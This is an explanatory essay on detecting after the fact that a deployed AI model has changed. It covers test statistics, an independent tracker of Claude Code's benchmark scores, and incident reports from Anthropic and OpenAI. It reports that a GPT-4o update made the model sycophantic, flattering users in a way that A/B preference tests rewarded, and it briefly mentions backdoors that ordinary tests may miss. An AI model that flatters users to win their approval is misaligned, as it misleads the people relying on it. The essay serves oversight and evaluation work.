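# Detecting after the fact that a deployed frontier AI model has changed

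## What counts as a change in a deployed model

Retrospective detection means deciding, from records already collected, whether and when a deployed AI system changed. Most of these systems are large language models, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer to the public through chat applications and through an API, the interface other software uses to send requests. Users choose a model by name, but the company runs it and can change it on any day, with or without notice. A developer who built a product on the model, or a regulator who assessed it once, may later want to know whether the system they tested in March was the one people were using in June.

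### What sits behind one name

A typed question passes through several layers before an answer comes back. The harness, which is the program around the model, adds the earlier conversation, a description of the tools the model may use, and the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the provider wrote and the user normally does not see. A safety filter may screen the request or the answer, and a router may send a sensitive conversation to another model. The assembled text then reaches the serving stack, which is the hardware and software that run the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) to generate output.

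The model computes a score zᵢ for each candidate next token *i*, and the sampling settings control how the software picks one. The most common setting is the temperature T, which makes the probability of picking token *i* P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). At a low T the software picks the highest-scoring token nearly every time, and raising T makes the answers vary more. Reasoning models also write out intermediate work before they answer, and a default effort setting controls how much.

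Each of these layers has changed while the model's name stayed the same. The dated cases below come from the companies' own accounts: OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers its coding agent.

| Layer | Change under an unchanged name | Date |
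|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, each with new post-training (the later stage of training that shapes style and conduct) | May 2024 to May 2025 |
| Serving stack | Anthropic changed its load balancing, which sent more short Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for long ones | 29 August 2025 |
| Sampling | Anthropic replaced an approximate way of finding the most probable tokens with an exact one | reported 17 September 2025 |
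| System prompt | OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational | 22 January 2026 |
| Harness | Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from Claude Code sessions that had sat idle for over an hour | 26 March 2026 |
| Default reasoning effort | OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10 January 2026 |
| Safety filters and routing | OpenAI began sending conversations that showed acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, where it had used reasoning models before | 3 October 2025 |

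The table should include fixes as well as faults. Anthropic introduced the exact method of finding probable tokens as a fix, but warned that in rare cases users might need to re-tune their sampling settings because of it.

The same model name can also refer to different systems on the same day. The Claude Code changes of spring 2026 did not affect the API, and OpenAI often notes that a change applies only to ChatGPT. Many API providers offer version-pinned names, but these are at best a promise that the model won't change, and the hardware and software running it still can.

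The table lists only what two companies chose to publish. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 API endpoints for more than four months and counted 37 suspected changes. When they wrote to some of the providers, two replied that they could not share details, and one of those added that it makes changes regularly.

### A definition of a behaviour shift

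A language model can answer the same question differently even when it hasn't changed, so two different answers are weak evidence of a change. Some of this variation is deliberate and comes from the temperature setting. Other variation is unintended, because the arithmetic is affected by other requests in the same processing batch and by the machine that serves the request. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the returned probabilities fluctuated around a steady average. One can instead compare the distribution of answers over time, meaning how often each possible answer would come up if one asked many times.

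P₀(y | x) is the probability that the system gave answer *y* to input *x* in an earlier period, P₁(y | x) is the same probability in a later period, and π(x) is how often each input occurs in the test. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) counts two systems as the same when π(x)P₀(y | x) = π(x)P₁(y | x) for all inputs and answers. Because π is the same on both sides, a change in what people ask cannot be mistaken for a change in how the system responds.

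Strict equality is hard to check and is more than most users need. Llama-3, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so an answer of 250 tokens can take 128,256²⁵⁰ forms. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, get around this with a scoring function B that turns each answer into a number between 0 and 1, for instance for how toxic it is. They then compare the two distributions of scores. A behaviour shift has occurred when

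D(B₀, B₁) > ε

where B₀ and B₁ are the distributions of scores on the same inputs in the two periods, D is a measure of distance between distributions and ε is a stated tolerance. Their D is the largest gap in averages that any function from a fixed family of neural networks can find between the two sets of scores. A cruder choice is the plain difference between two mean scores, which is how Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, define a shift.

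If the tolerance ε is set to 0, any difference counts as a shift. Richter and colleagues also tried basing it on variation that users already accept. For toxicity, they used the distance between Llama-3 and itself under different sampling settings, about 0.0038. For translation, they used the distance between the model with only an instruction in its prompt and the model with a few worked examples, about 0.0072. However testers choose the tolerance, they have to fix it before looking at the scores, since afterwards they can always pick a value just below the observed difference.

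Whether a model counts as having shifted therefore depends on the inputs, score and tolerance used. A backdoor, a hidden response that only a rare trigger sets off, may not change the scores on ordinary prompts. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find backdoors.

### Different, differently behaved, worse

People who complain that a model "has changed" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

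A deployed system has changed if any of its parts has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) writes this as θ₀ ≠ θ₁, where θ₀ and θ₁ are the model's parameters at two times, but for a deployed system the comparison has to include every layer in the table above. The system's behaviour has changed if D(B₀, B₁) > ε. Claiming that the behaviour is worse also requires knowing which direction the score moved and having a reason to regard that direction as bad.

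Ciaperoni and colleagues separate these kinds of change with an invented example, in which all the numbers are assumed. A model for medical questions tells users to call for urgent help in 85% of the cases where it should. The developer fine-tunes it (trains it further) on medical material, and the figure rises to 90%. The system has changed, but the rise is within the tolerance of 10 percentage points, so there is no behaviour shift on this score, and nothing has got worse. The developer then adds an instruction to reason step by step, and the figure drops to 20% although the weights stay the same. Someone who checked only the weights would have flagged the harmless fine-tuning but missed the dangerous effect of the new instruction.

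Behaviour can also shift for the better. When Richter and colleagues compared Llama-3 with a model built for many languages, the mean translation score rose from 0.168 to 0.297. Their test detected a difference in nearly every run after 100 samples, but it could not distinguish an improvement from a decline. Behaviour can also shift while the average score stays the same. Suppose a model answers only the first fifty of a hundred questions correctly in March and only the other fifty in June. Its accuracy is 50% both times, but a user who needs the first fifty now gets only wrong answers.

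Whether a change makes a model worse often depends on who is using it. OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time because it had observed that users preferred faster responses, but the same change may well have been a loss for someone with a hard proof to check. I would therefore call a model "worse" only on a named measure and for a named use, and not when a test has shown only that the model changed.

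### The shapes a change can take

In statistics, the simplest kind of change is one in which a score Zₜ follows a distribution F₀ up to an unknown time κ and another distribution F₁ after it (notation from Xie, 2026, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*). The time κ is the change point, and each stretch in which the process stays the same is a regime. New weights that go live for everyone on one day and stay in place produce this kind of change.

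Slow drift has no single κ. It can come from many small releases, and a definition that compares each version only with the one before it can miss it. The formula of Ciaperoni and colleagues has this flaw. With a tolerance of 10 points, for example, assumed scores of 90, 81, 72 and 63 never count as a change, though the total fall is 27 points. Comparing every version with one fixed reference fixes this. A staged rollout can also look like drift, because the average across users shifts gradually as more of them move to the new version, even though each user sees an abrupt change.

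Some changes are temporary. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI mistakenly lowered the Extended thinking time of GPT-5.2, and it restored the setting on 4 February. Someone who tested the model on the fifth of every month would have missed the change, because their tests would have fallen before the mistake and after the repair. Testing on the first of the month would have produced one low score, in February, which the tester might have attributed to chance.

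Other changes reach only some users, which makes them the hardest to detect in averages. According to Anthropic, a routing error in August 2025 affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in its worst hour. If affected answers were 20 percentage points less likely to be correct, overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.16 points at first and 3.2 points in the worst hour. The routing was also "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server tended to stay there. That user could correctly report that the model had become worse even though almost everyone else saw no change.

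### Evaluation series and monitoring series

An investigator usually works from one of two kinds of record. An evaluation series consists of scores from the same test, repeated over time. A monitoring series consists of counts or rates from real use, such as flagged actions, errors or complaints.

An evaluation series keeps the inputs fixed, so if the score changes by more than chance allows, either the system or the measurement has changed, and harder questions from users can't be the cause. But it can detect a change only in what the test measures, only on the route by which the tester reached the model, and only between the dates of two runs. A test sent through the API would have missed the Claude Code changes. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy (excessive agreeableness) when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic in spring 2025. Frequent runs also cost money. Chauvin and colleagues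 mention a public project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

A monitoring series covers what people actually do with the system, and it has few gaps. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. But the inputs in such a series are never fixed. Xie lists what can drift in a deployed system besides the model: the prompts, the mix of users, the documents it retrieves, the tools, and the refusal policy. A rise in flags may come from any of these, or from a change in the program that does the flagging. OpenAI could suspect its new deployment, but an outsider with the same flag data and no release log would have had much less evidence about the cause.

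A monitoring series is better for noticing shifts in results that nobody thought to test for, but an evaluation series makes it easier to attribute a shift to the system, so the two complement each other.

### Null hypothesis, false alarm, power, delay

The null hypothesis is the starting assumption, and we reject it only if the data fit it badly. Here it is that nothing changed, or that any change stayed within the tolerance. Because the record is noisy, a test can be wrong in two ways. It can report a change where none occurred, which is called a false alarm, or it can miss a real change. The test's power is the probability that it reports a change of a given size when there is one.

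An example shows how they conflict. Suppose a system answers 80% of a certain kind of question correctly. Each week a tester asks it 200 such questions and reports a change if it gets fewer than 150 right.

- If nothing has changed, chance alone brings the count below 150 in between 3% and 4% of weeks. That is the false-alarm rate of a single run.
- If the true accuracy has fallen to 70%, the rule reports it in about 93% of weeks, so its power against a 10-point fall is 93%.
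- If the true accuracy has fallen to 77%, the power is only about 22%.

A week without an alarm is therefore good evidence against a large change but almost no evidence against a small one. Lowering the threshold from 150 would reduce both false alarms and power; only more data can reduce false alarms while increasing power. The same tradeoff applies to real tests. Gao and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate at 5% and, with an average of ten samples per prompt, reached a median power of 77.4% against a range of altered models, which means a typical alteration would still go undetected almost a quarter of the time.

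Because the test is repeated every week, the rule above has a more than 80% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 52 weeks in which the model doesn't change. Detection delay, the time between a change and its first report, depends on the test's statistical power. On average, the first report comes with the first weekly run or soon after it for the fall to 70%, and takes between four and five runs for the fall to 77%.

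### Looking back instead of keeping watch

A live alarm can use only the data collected so far. In Xie's notation, it goes off at the first time *t* when a statistic computed from Z₁, …, Zₜ exceeds a threshold *b*. Its designer has to balance false alarms against delay, because people keep using a faulty system until the alarm goes off.

Retrospective detection can use data from both sides of the suspected date. In the weekly example, suppose someone suspects a particular release and compares the 20 runs before it with the 20 after it, which gives 4,000 answers on each side. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this comparison has about 90% power to detect a fall from 80% to 77%, compared with 22% for a single weekly run. The result comes 20 weeks after the release, which is too late for a rollback but still useful for deciding whether two sets of published results are comparable.

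That calculation assumes that the date came from a source other than the record being tested, such as a release note. An investigator who picks the week with the biggest drop in the record, and then tests it as if it had been chosen in advance, will find "changes" in pure noise far more often than 5% of the time.

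## Telling a change from chance in evaluation scores

An unchanged model's test scores vary because its answers vary. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, reports that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Someone who sees a pass rate fall from 58% to 54% therefore needs to know how large a fall chance alone could produce.

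### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose a test has *n* tasks and the system passes each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. A single score then has mean *p* and variance p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, so the number of passes has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number of passes by *n* gives the pass rate and divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one:

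SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true pass rate is 58%, its measured rate on 50 tasks has a standard error of 7.0 percentage points. The measured rate will fall within about 1.96 standard errors, or 13.7 points, of the true rate 95% of the time. Halving that margin requires four times as many tasks.

A comparison of two dates involves two measured rates, and either may be off. If the two sets of scores are independent, their variances add:

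SE(difference) = √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁)

With equal numbers of tasks on both dates, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 1.4 times that of one score, so two runs of 50 tasks have to differ by about 19 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for both standard errors and asks researchers to print the standard error beneath every score. However, typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small, according to an analysis by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

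### Comparing task by task

If the tester used the same tasks on both dates, the two scores are not independent, because a task that was hard in March is probably still hard in June. An unusually easy set of tasks raises both scores and leaves the difference between them alone. The correct variance takes this into account:

Var(difference) = Var(score₀) + Var(score₁) − 2 Cov(score₀, score₁)

The covariance measures how far the two scores rise and fall together from task to task. If the task scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the last term removes half of the total. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

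Pass-or-fail tasks allow an even simpler method. Let *b* be the number of tasks that the system passed before and failed after, and *c* the number that went the other way. The pass rate has fallen by (b − c)/n, and tasks with the same result on both dates don't affect it. If the system is no worse than before, each changed result is equally likely to go either way, so *b* behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, based their test for degraded models on this idea, which McNemar published in 1947.

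Comparing results task by task can provide evidence of a decline when the total scores don't. Suppose a system passes 500 of 1,000 tasks in March and 470 in June. The totals show a drop of 3 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2, and chance would produce a drop at least that large about 9% of the time. The individual results show that 65 tasks went from pass to fail and 35 from fail to pass. If the system had not changed, each of these 100 tasks would have been equally likely to switch in either direction, and 65 or more would have gone from pass to fail only about 0.2% of the time.

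Kübler and colleagues tried their test on Llama-3.1 8B with 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Repeating the identical command flipped 1.3% of the results but changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, and changes of hardware or software that should in theory make no difference flipped up to 2.8%. The test flagged none of these. They then tried compressed versions of the model, which do part of the arithmetic with fewer bits. One version flipped 8.7% of the results without any loss of accuracy. Another flipped 9.0%, but more of its flips went from right to wrong, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 points. Counting flips alone would not have distinguished the two versions, but the test flagged only the second, with a p-value of about 0.00002 (the probability of a drop at least that large if nothing had got worse).

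Their abstract says the test can detect a drop as small as 0.3 points, but the evidence for that figure is weaker. It comes from a larger model and 20,282 questions, and the three ways of combining the benchmarks gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. They flag a model if any of the three is below 0.05, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

A tester can also leave out tasks whose results never flip from run to run, which saves a lot of money over a year of weekly tests. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with a little randomness in the sampling, and found 5,604 questions whose result never varied. The remaining questions contained 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed versions later caused. However, a shortened test would miss a change that breaks only tasks the model used to pass every time, so I would keep some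 of those.

### Repeated runs of one task

Testers who can't afford more tasks often run the same ones several times. Miller separates two sources of error to show what this buys. Let xᵢ be the probability that the system passes task *i*. The xᵢ differ because some tasks are harder than others, and each single run adds luck with variance σᵢ² = xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). If a tester runs *n* tasks *K* times each, the variance of the average score is

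SE² = (Var(xᵢ) + mean(σᵢ²)/K)/n

Repeating the runs reduces only the luck. Miller's example assumes that difficulty is spread evenly, so every value of xᵢ between 0 and 1 is equally common. Then Var(xᵢ) is 1/12 and the average luck is 1/6. Running each task twice reduces the variance by a third, running it four times reduces it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. On that assumption, 50 tasks can't measure the system's general ability more precisely than 150 different tasks run once, however often the 50 are repeated. Running each of the 50 tasks 13 times produces 650 results, but the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would be equally informative, is only about 130.

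Entering n = 650 into the simple formula therefore gives too small a standard error for the general score. Miller found a similar problem in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *evalci* cites this threefold gap as if it applied to repeated answers to one question, but Miller measured it on questions that share a passage. The remedy in both cases is to average the runs of each task and compute the standard error from those averages, or to resample whole questions together with all their variants, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does.

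Repeats are more useful if the question is only whether the system changed on these 50 tasks. Task difficulty then cancels out of the comparison, and enough runs can make the remaining random variation as small as the tester likes. Repeats still can't show that the change extends to other tasks. Suppose the effect of a release varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even with endless repeats, the average change over 50 tasks would estimate the change on coding tasks in general only to within about 2.8 points either way.

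### Marginlab's daily test of Claude Code

Marginlab, which describes itself as independent of the model developers, runs a public tracker of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It set up the tracker after Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem. Every day it gives Claude Code 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a Scale AI coding benchmark. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. For a later version of the tracker, qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes Marginlab's method, which is to always use the latest release of Claude Code. The tracker therefore measures the whole product, and a lower score may come from either the harness or the model.

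In late January 2026, when the model was Opus 4.5, the tracker showed a baseline of 58% and a pass rate of about 54% over 655 runs in 30 days. It labelled the drop statistically significant, and qwesr123 posted it on the forum Hacker News, in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces. Marginlab explained in the thread that it models each test as a yes-or-no random variable and computes 95% intervals around the daily, weekly and monthly pass rates.

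If the unchanged system's pass rate is exactly 58%, a score from 655 runs has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a 4-point drop just exceeds the roughly 3.8 points needed for significance at the 5% level. But the 58% is itself an estimate, and a forum user called crazygringo objected that Marginlab seemed to count the uncertainty in the new score and ignore that in the old one. If the baseline also came from about 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points and the threshold rises to about 5.3. Chance would then produce a gap of at least 4 points, in either direction, about 14% of the time.

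For a drop of exactly 4 points to pass the threshold, the baseline would have needed about 5,500 runs. At 50 runs a day, collecting them would have taken more than three months, and Opus 4.5 had only been out since late November. The tracker's graph began on 8 January, so it showed no earlier month for comparison. Another user suspected that Marginlab had picked a high starting point, while others replied that it had probably just started collecting data then. It is unclear from the thread where the 58% came from. If it came from an unusually good early stretch, later scores would tend to be lower even if the system hadn't changed.

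The 5.3-point threshold may be too strict, because the tracker apparently used the same 50 tasks every day. If so, the tasks' difficulty cancels out between days, and the threshold depends on how consistently the system passes or fails each task.

| What the investigator assumes about the 58% baseline | Drop needed to clear the 5% bar over 655 runs |
|---|---|
| It is exact | 3.8 points |
| It comes from another 655 runs, on different tasks | 5.3 points |
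| It comes from 655 runs of the same tasks, with difficulty spread evenly (assumed) | 4.4 points |
| It comes from 655 runs of the same tasks, each of which the system passes either 85% or 15% of the time (assumed) | 3.9 points |

We can't tell from the published totals which row applies, but we could from the results for each task. All four rows also leave out the effect of anything the runs share, such as server problems on the day they ran.

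A statistically insignificant result would not show that Claude Code was as good as before. With a baseline of 655 runs on different tasks, the test would miss a real fall of 4 points about 70% of the time. The January figures suggest a small decline but are also compatible with no decline.

### More tasks, more runs, or a longer wait

A forum user, ofirpress, who said he co-authored the original SWE-bench, thought that much of the movement in the scores could come from the small sample. He would have used 300 tasks and run the whole set five or ten times a day. Assuming an exact baseline, going from 50 to 300 tasks would by itself lower the threshold for a single day from 13.7 points to 5.6. The repeats would lower it further.

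He also mentioned overloaded servers as a source of random variation. Another user answered that a decline caused by overload is exactly what such a test should detect. Both have a point. A customer who gets worse code on a busy afternoon has a real complaint, whatever the cause, but a test that runs once a day can't distinguish a bad afternoon from a bad week. Spreading the same number of runs across several times of day would help.

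When another user asked whether 50 tasks were enough, the tracker's developer conceded that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful and said that weekly totals were more sensitive. Cost limited the sample size. The daily run would have cost about $100 to $150 at API prices, so Marginlab was using a $200-a-month subscription instead. At $2 to $3 per task, the 1,500 to 3,000 daily runs that ofirpress had in mind would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

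Pooling runs across days costs less. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the thresholds used by the later version of the tracker as 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The simple formula gives the same figure for 50 runs, assuming a pass rate near 50% and an exact baseline. For the longer periods it gives 5.2 and 2.6 points, so Marginlab's thresholds are slightly too low even before allowing for uncertainty in the baseline. That uncertainty matters more over longer periods. A baseline of 1,400 runs adds hardly anything to the error of one day's score, but it raises the threshold for a month of 1,400 runs by about 40%.

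Weekly and monthly averages also dilute a short fault. If a fault lasts three days, a weekly average shows at most three sevenths of the drop in score, and a monthly average about a tenth.

### The harness fault of 26 January

Thariq, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team, replied in the frontpage thread that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the Claude Code harness on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January, as soon as the company found it. He asked users to update. In answer to a question, he said that Anthropic had its own tests for degradation and that the team had since added tests for this fault. He added that harnesses were hard to evaluate because people use them for so many different tasks. He didn't say what the fault was or how much it had lowered performance.

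This reply does not confirm the tracker's result, because the fault lasted only three days, counting both end dates. If the runs were spread evenly over 30 days, a tenth of them fell in that period, and the pass rate on those days would have had to drop by 40 points, from 58% to 18%, to lower the monthly average by 4 points.

The runs were probably not spread evenly, however. At 50 a day, 655 runs fill only about 13 days. If Marginlab completed all 50 tasks on each of the three faulty days, those days supplied 150 of the 655 runs, or 23%, and a drop of about 17.5 points on those days would have been enough to produce the whole 4-point decline. The rate would still have had to fall from 58% to about 40% on three days in a row. One user in the thread quoted 50%, apparently for a single day. If the rate was 50% on all three days, the fault explains between 0.8 and 1.8 points of the decline,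 depending on how many runs those days contributed.

Some or all of the rest of the decline may be chance. Removing 150 runs at a 50% pass rate leaves 505 runs at about 55%. That is 2.8 points below the baseline, less than the 4.3 points needed for statistical significance with 505 runs, even if the baseline is exact. Claude Code may also have changed in other ways, since Marginlab installed each new release as it came out. One user claimed to have noticed the problem before 26 January, and if the fault started earlier, a smaller daily drop would account for the decline. Anthropic's reply shows that a fault existed on certain dates, but not whether Claude Code's pass rate fell by 4 points over the month, or why.

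The dates came from Anthropic, not from the graph, so anyone with the daily results could test them directly without correcting for a search through many possible dates. Using only the totals, the score for the 150 runs of 26 to 28 January would have to differ from the score for the other 505 by about 9 points to be statistically significant. A task-by-task comparison would probably require a smaller difference.

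## Why standard evaluations missed real degradations

Anthropic and OpenAI know their release dates and can see far more of their systems than an outside tracker like Marginlab. Even so, in three incidents between April 2025 and April 2026, users complained about changes in behaviour that the company's own evaluations had missed or shown as minor.

### Three incidents

The faults of August and September 2025 were in Anthropic's serving stack. From 5 August, some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers meant for long inputs, and this misrouting grew sharply with a load-balancing change on 29 August. A misconfiguration on 25 August made some servers occasionally give high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. A third fault sometimes made the software drop the most probable token. Anthropic dates this fault to 25 August in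 one place and 26 August in another. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden it until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. On 29 August it posted a notice about a fault in Opus 4.1 that had lasted 56.5 hours and ended the day before (reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic*, 2025). Anthropic gave dates for the Sonnet 4 misrouting in a status report, *Model output quality* (2025), posted on 9 September, 35 days after the misrouting began.

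The Claude Code changes of spring 2026 did not alter the model's weights. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking could make the interface look frozen. On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from idle sessions. This should have happened only once after a pause, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, so Claude Code kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March and published its explanation on 23 April.

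OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was too flattering. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. In its second, it added that several changes that had each looked useful alone may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

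| Change | Dates | Who was exposed | Days until the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 30 |
| Corrupted output | from 25 August 2025 | some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 3 for the Opus models, 8 for Sonnet 4 |
| Dropped tokens | from 25 or 26 August 2025 | some requests to Haiku 3.5, probably some to Opus 3 | 9 or 10 for Haiku 3.5, 17 or 18 for Opus 3 |
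| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default | 34 |
| Lost reasoning history | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Claude Code sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 15 |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code users on three models | 4 |
| Sycophancy update | 24 to 28 April 2025 | everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 4, to the start of the rollback |

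Some of these dates are approximate. Anthropic deployed its routing fix on 4 September, but the fix didn't reach all of its own platform until 16 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays a Reddit user's claim that the length-limit instruction was still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed it.

The start of OpenAI's incident depends on which update one counts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). They report that in March, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no one had before. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Those included the late-March version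 that OpenAI had just restored, which its release notes date to March 27. If the incident began then, OpenAI took a month to detect it instead of three days, and the rollback undid only part of the shift.

### How an average hides a partial fault

Suppose a fault reaches a share *f* of requests and lowers the chance of success on those requests by *d*. The average success rate then falls by only f × d. For the measured difference to exceed the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, at 2.80 in all. Putting in the standard error for two independent periods and solving for the number of trials in each gives

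n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (f × d)²

where p₀ is the success rate before the fault and p₁ = p₀ − f × d is the rate during it. Anthropic has not published how much misrouting lowered the success rate, so the following figures keep the earlier assumption of a 20-point loss on each misrouted request and also assume a normal success rate of 50%.

| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average | Trials needed in each period |
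|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | about 1.5 million |
| 16% | 3.2 points | about 3,800 |
| 100% | 20 points | about 90 |

The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the share, so when the share grew 20-fold, the number fell by a factor of 400. Marginlab's coding runs would have cost $2 to $3 per task at API prices. At that rate, the trials in the first row would cost between $3 million and $4.6 million per period, and those in the second would cost roughly $10,000. But the 16% figure was for a single hour, so a tester would have had to run all 3,800 trials within that hour.

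The assumed 20-point loss may be too high for a benchmark. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and a coding task counts as a pass if the final result is correct, even if Claude made mistakes along the way. If the loss were 5 points, detecting a fault in 0.8% of requests would take about 25 million trials per period. The formula also treats every trial as independent, but Anthropic's routing was sticky, so several requests from one conversation would carry less information than the same number of requests from separate conversations.

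Using the same tasks in both periods can considerably reduce the number of tasks needed. If a fault turned 0.16% of results from pass to fail, on top of the 1.3% that flipped when Kübler and colleagues repeated an identical command, a task-by-task comparison would need about 45,000 tasks to detect the fault with 80% power. Coding agents' results probably vary more between runs than results on the short benchmark questions in that experiment, so testing agents would require more tasks.

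The last row of the table suggests that comparing servers with each other can take fewer trials than comparing dates. If every request in one group of servers goes wrong, 90 trials on that group and 90 on another are enough. OpenAI did something like this for Codex, its coding agent, after complaints in autumn 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slight problems on some older machines and removed them. But this method requires the tester to guess the right way to divide the traffic, and an outsider usually can't choose which server answers.

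### Sessions and builds that the tests left out

The fault that lost reasoning history appeared only after a session had sat idle for an hour. A typical benchmark gives the agent a task and lets it work straight through to the end, so the fault affects none of the test runs, however common it is in real use. Running more trials would not have helped. The change that introduced the fault also passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff.

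Anthropic's staff also used a different system from the public. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the program displays thinking suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public build. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the public setup and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off. Marginlab's tracker avoids this problem by installing the public release, but its coding tasks would probably not have included an hour's pause.

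The bug left traces outside the quality scores. Each time the program dropped old reasoning, the next request no longer matched the text that Anthropic's servers had stored to make repeated requests cheaper. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. A daily count of these failed matches might have dated the fault more precisely than a benchmark could, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it had such a count.

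Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort before the company made it the default, so this was not a degradation that evaluations missed. The company accepted the loss in exchange for much faster answers. It announced the change in a dialog inside the product but misjudged how much users would mind.

### Overlapping changes

Between 4 and 26 March 2026, only the lower effort setting was in force. The loss of reasoning history overlapped with it until 7 April and continued alone until 10 April. None of the three changes was active from then until 16 April, when the length limit took effect. Someone who compared the last week of March with the first week of April would have found little difference, because Claude Code was impaired in both. Users' experiences also differed depending on whether they resumed old sessions and whether they had set the effort back to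 high. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

The same thing had happened the previous August. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and some users saw nothing wrong. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not connect the two at first because the change was routine. The release log included that date, but it also included the two deployments of 25 and 26 August, so the timing of the complaints alone could not have shown which one was responsible.

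### No test for the quality that changed

The GPT-4o update reached everyone who used the model in ChatGPT, so dilution can't explain why evaluations missed the degradation. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back every day.

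People often like flattery, so a flattering model can do well on both of these measures. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI's deployment process still didn't include one. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, by Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, criticises this gap. Even a good test could have understated the problem if OpenAI had compared the April version only with the March one, which was already too flattering according to Altman.

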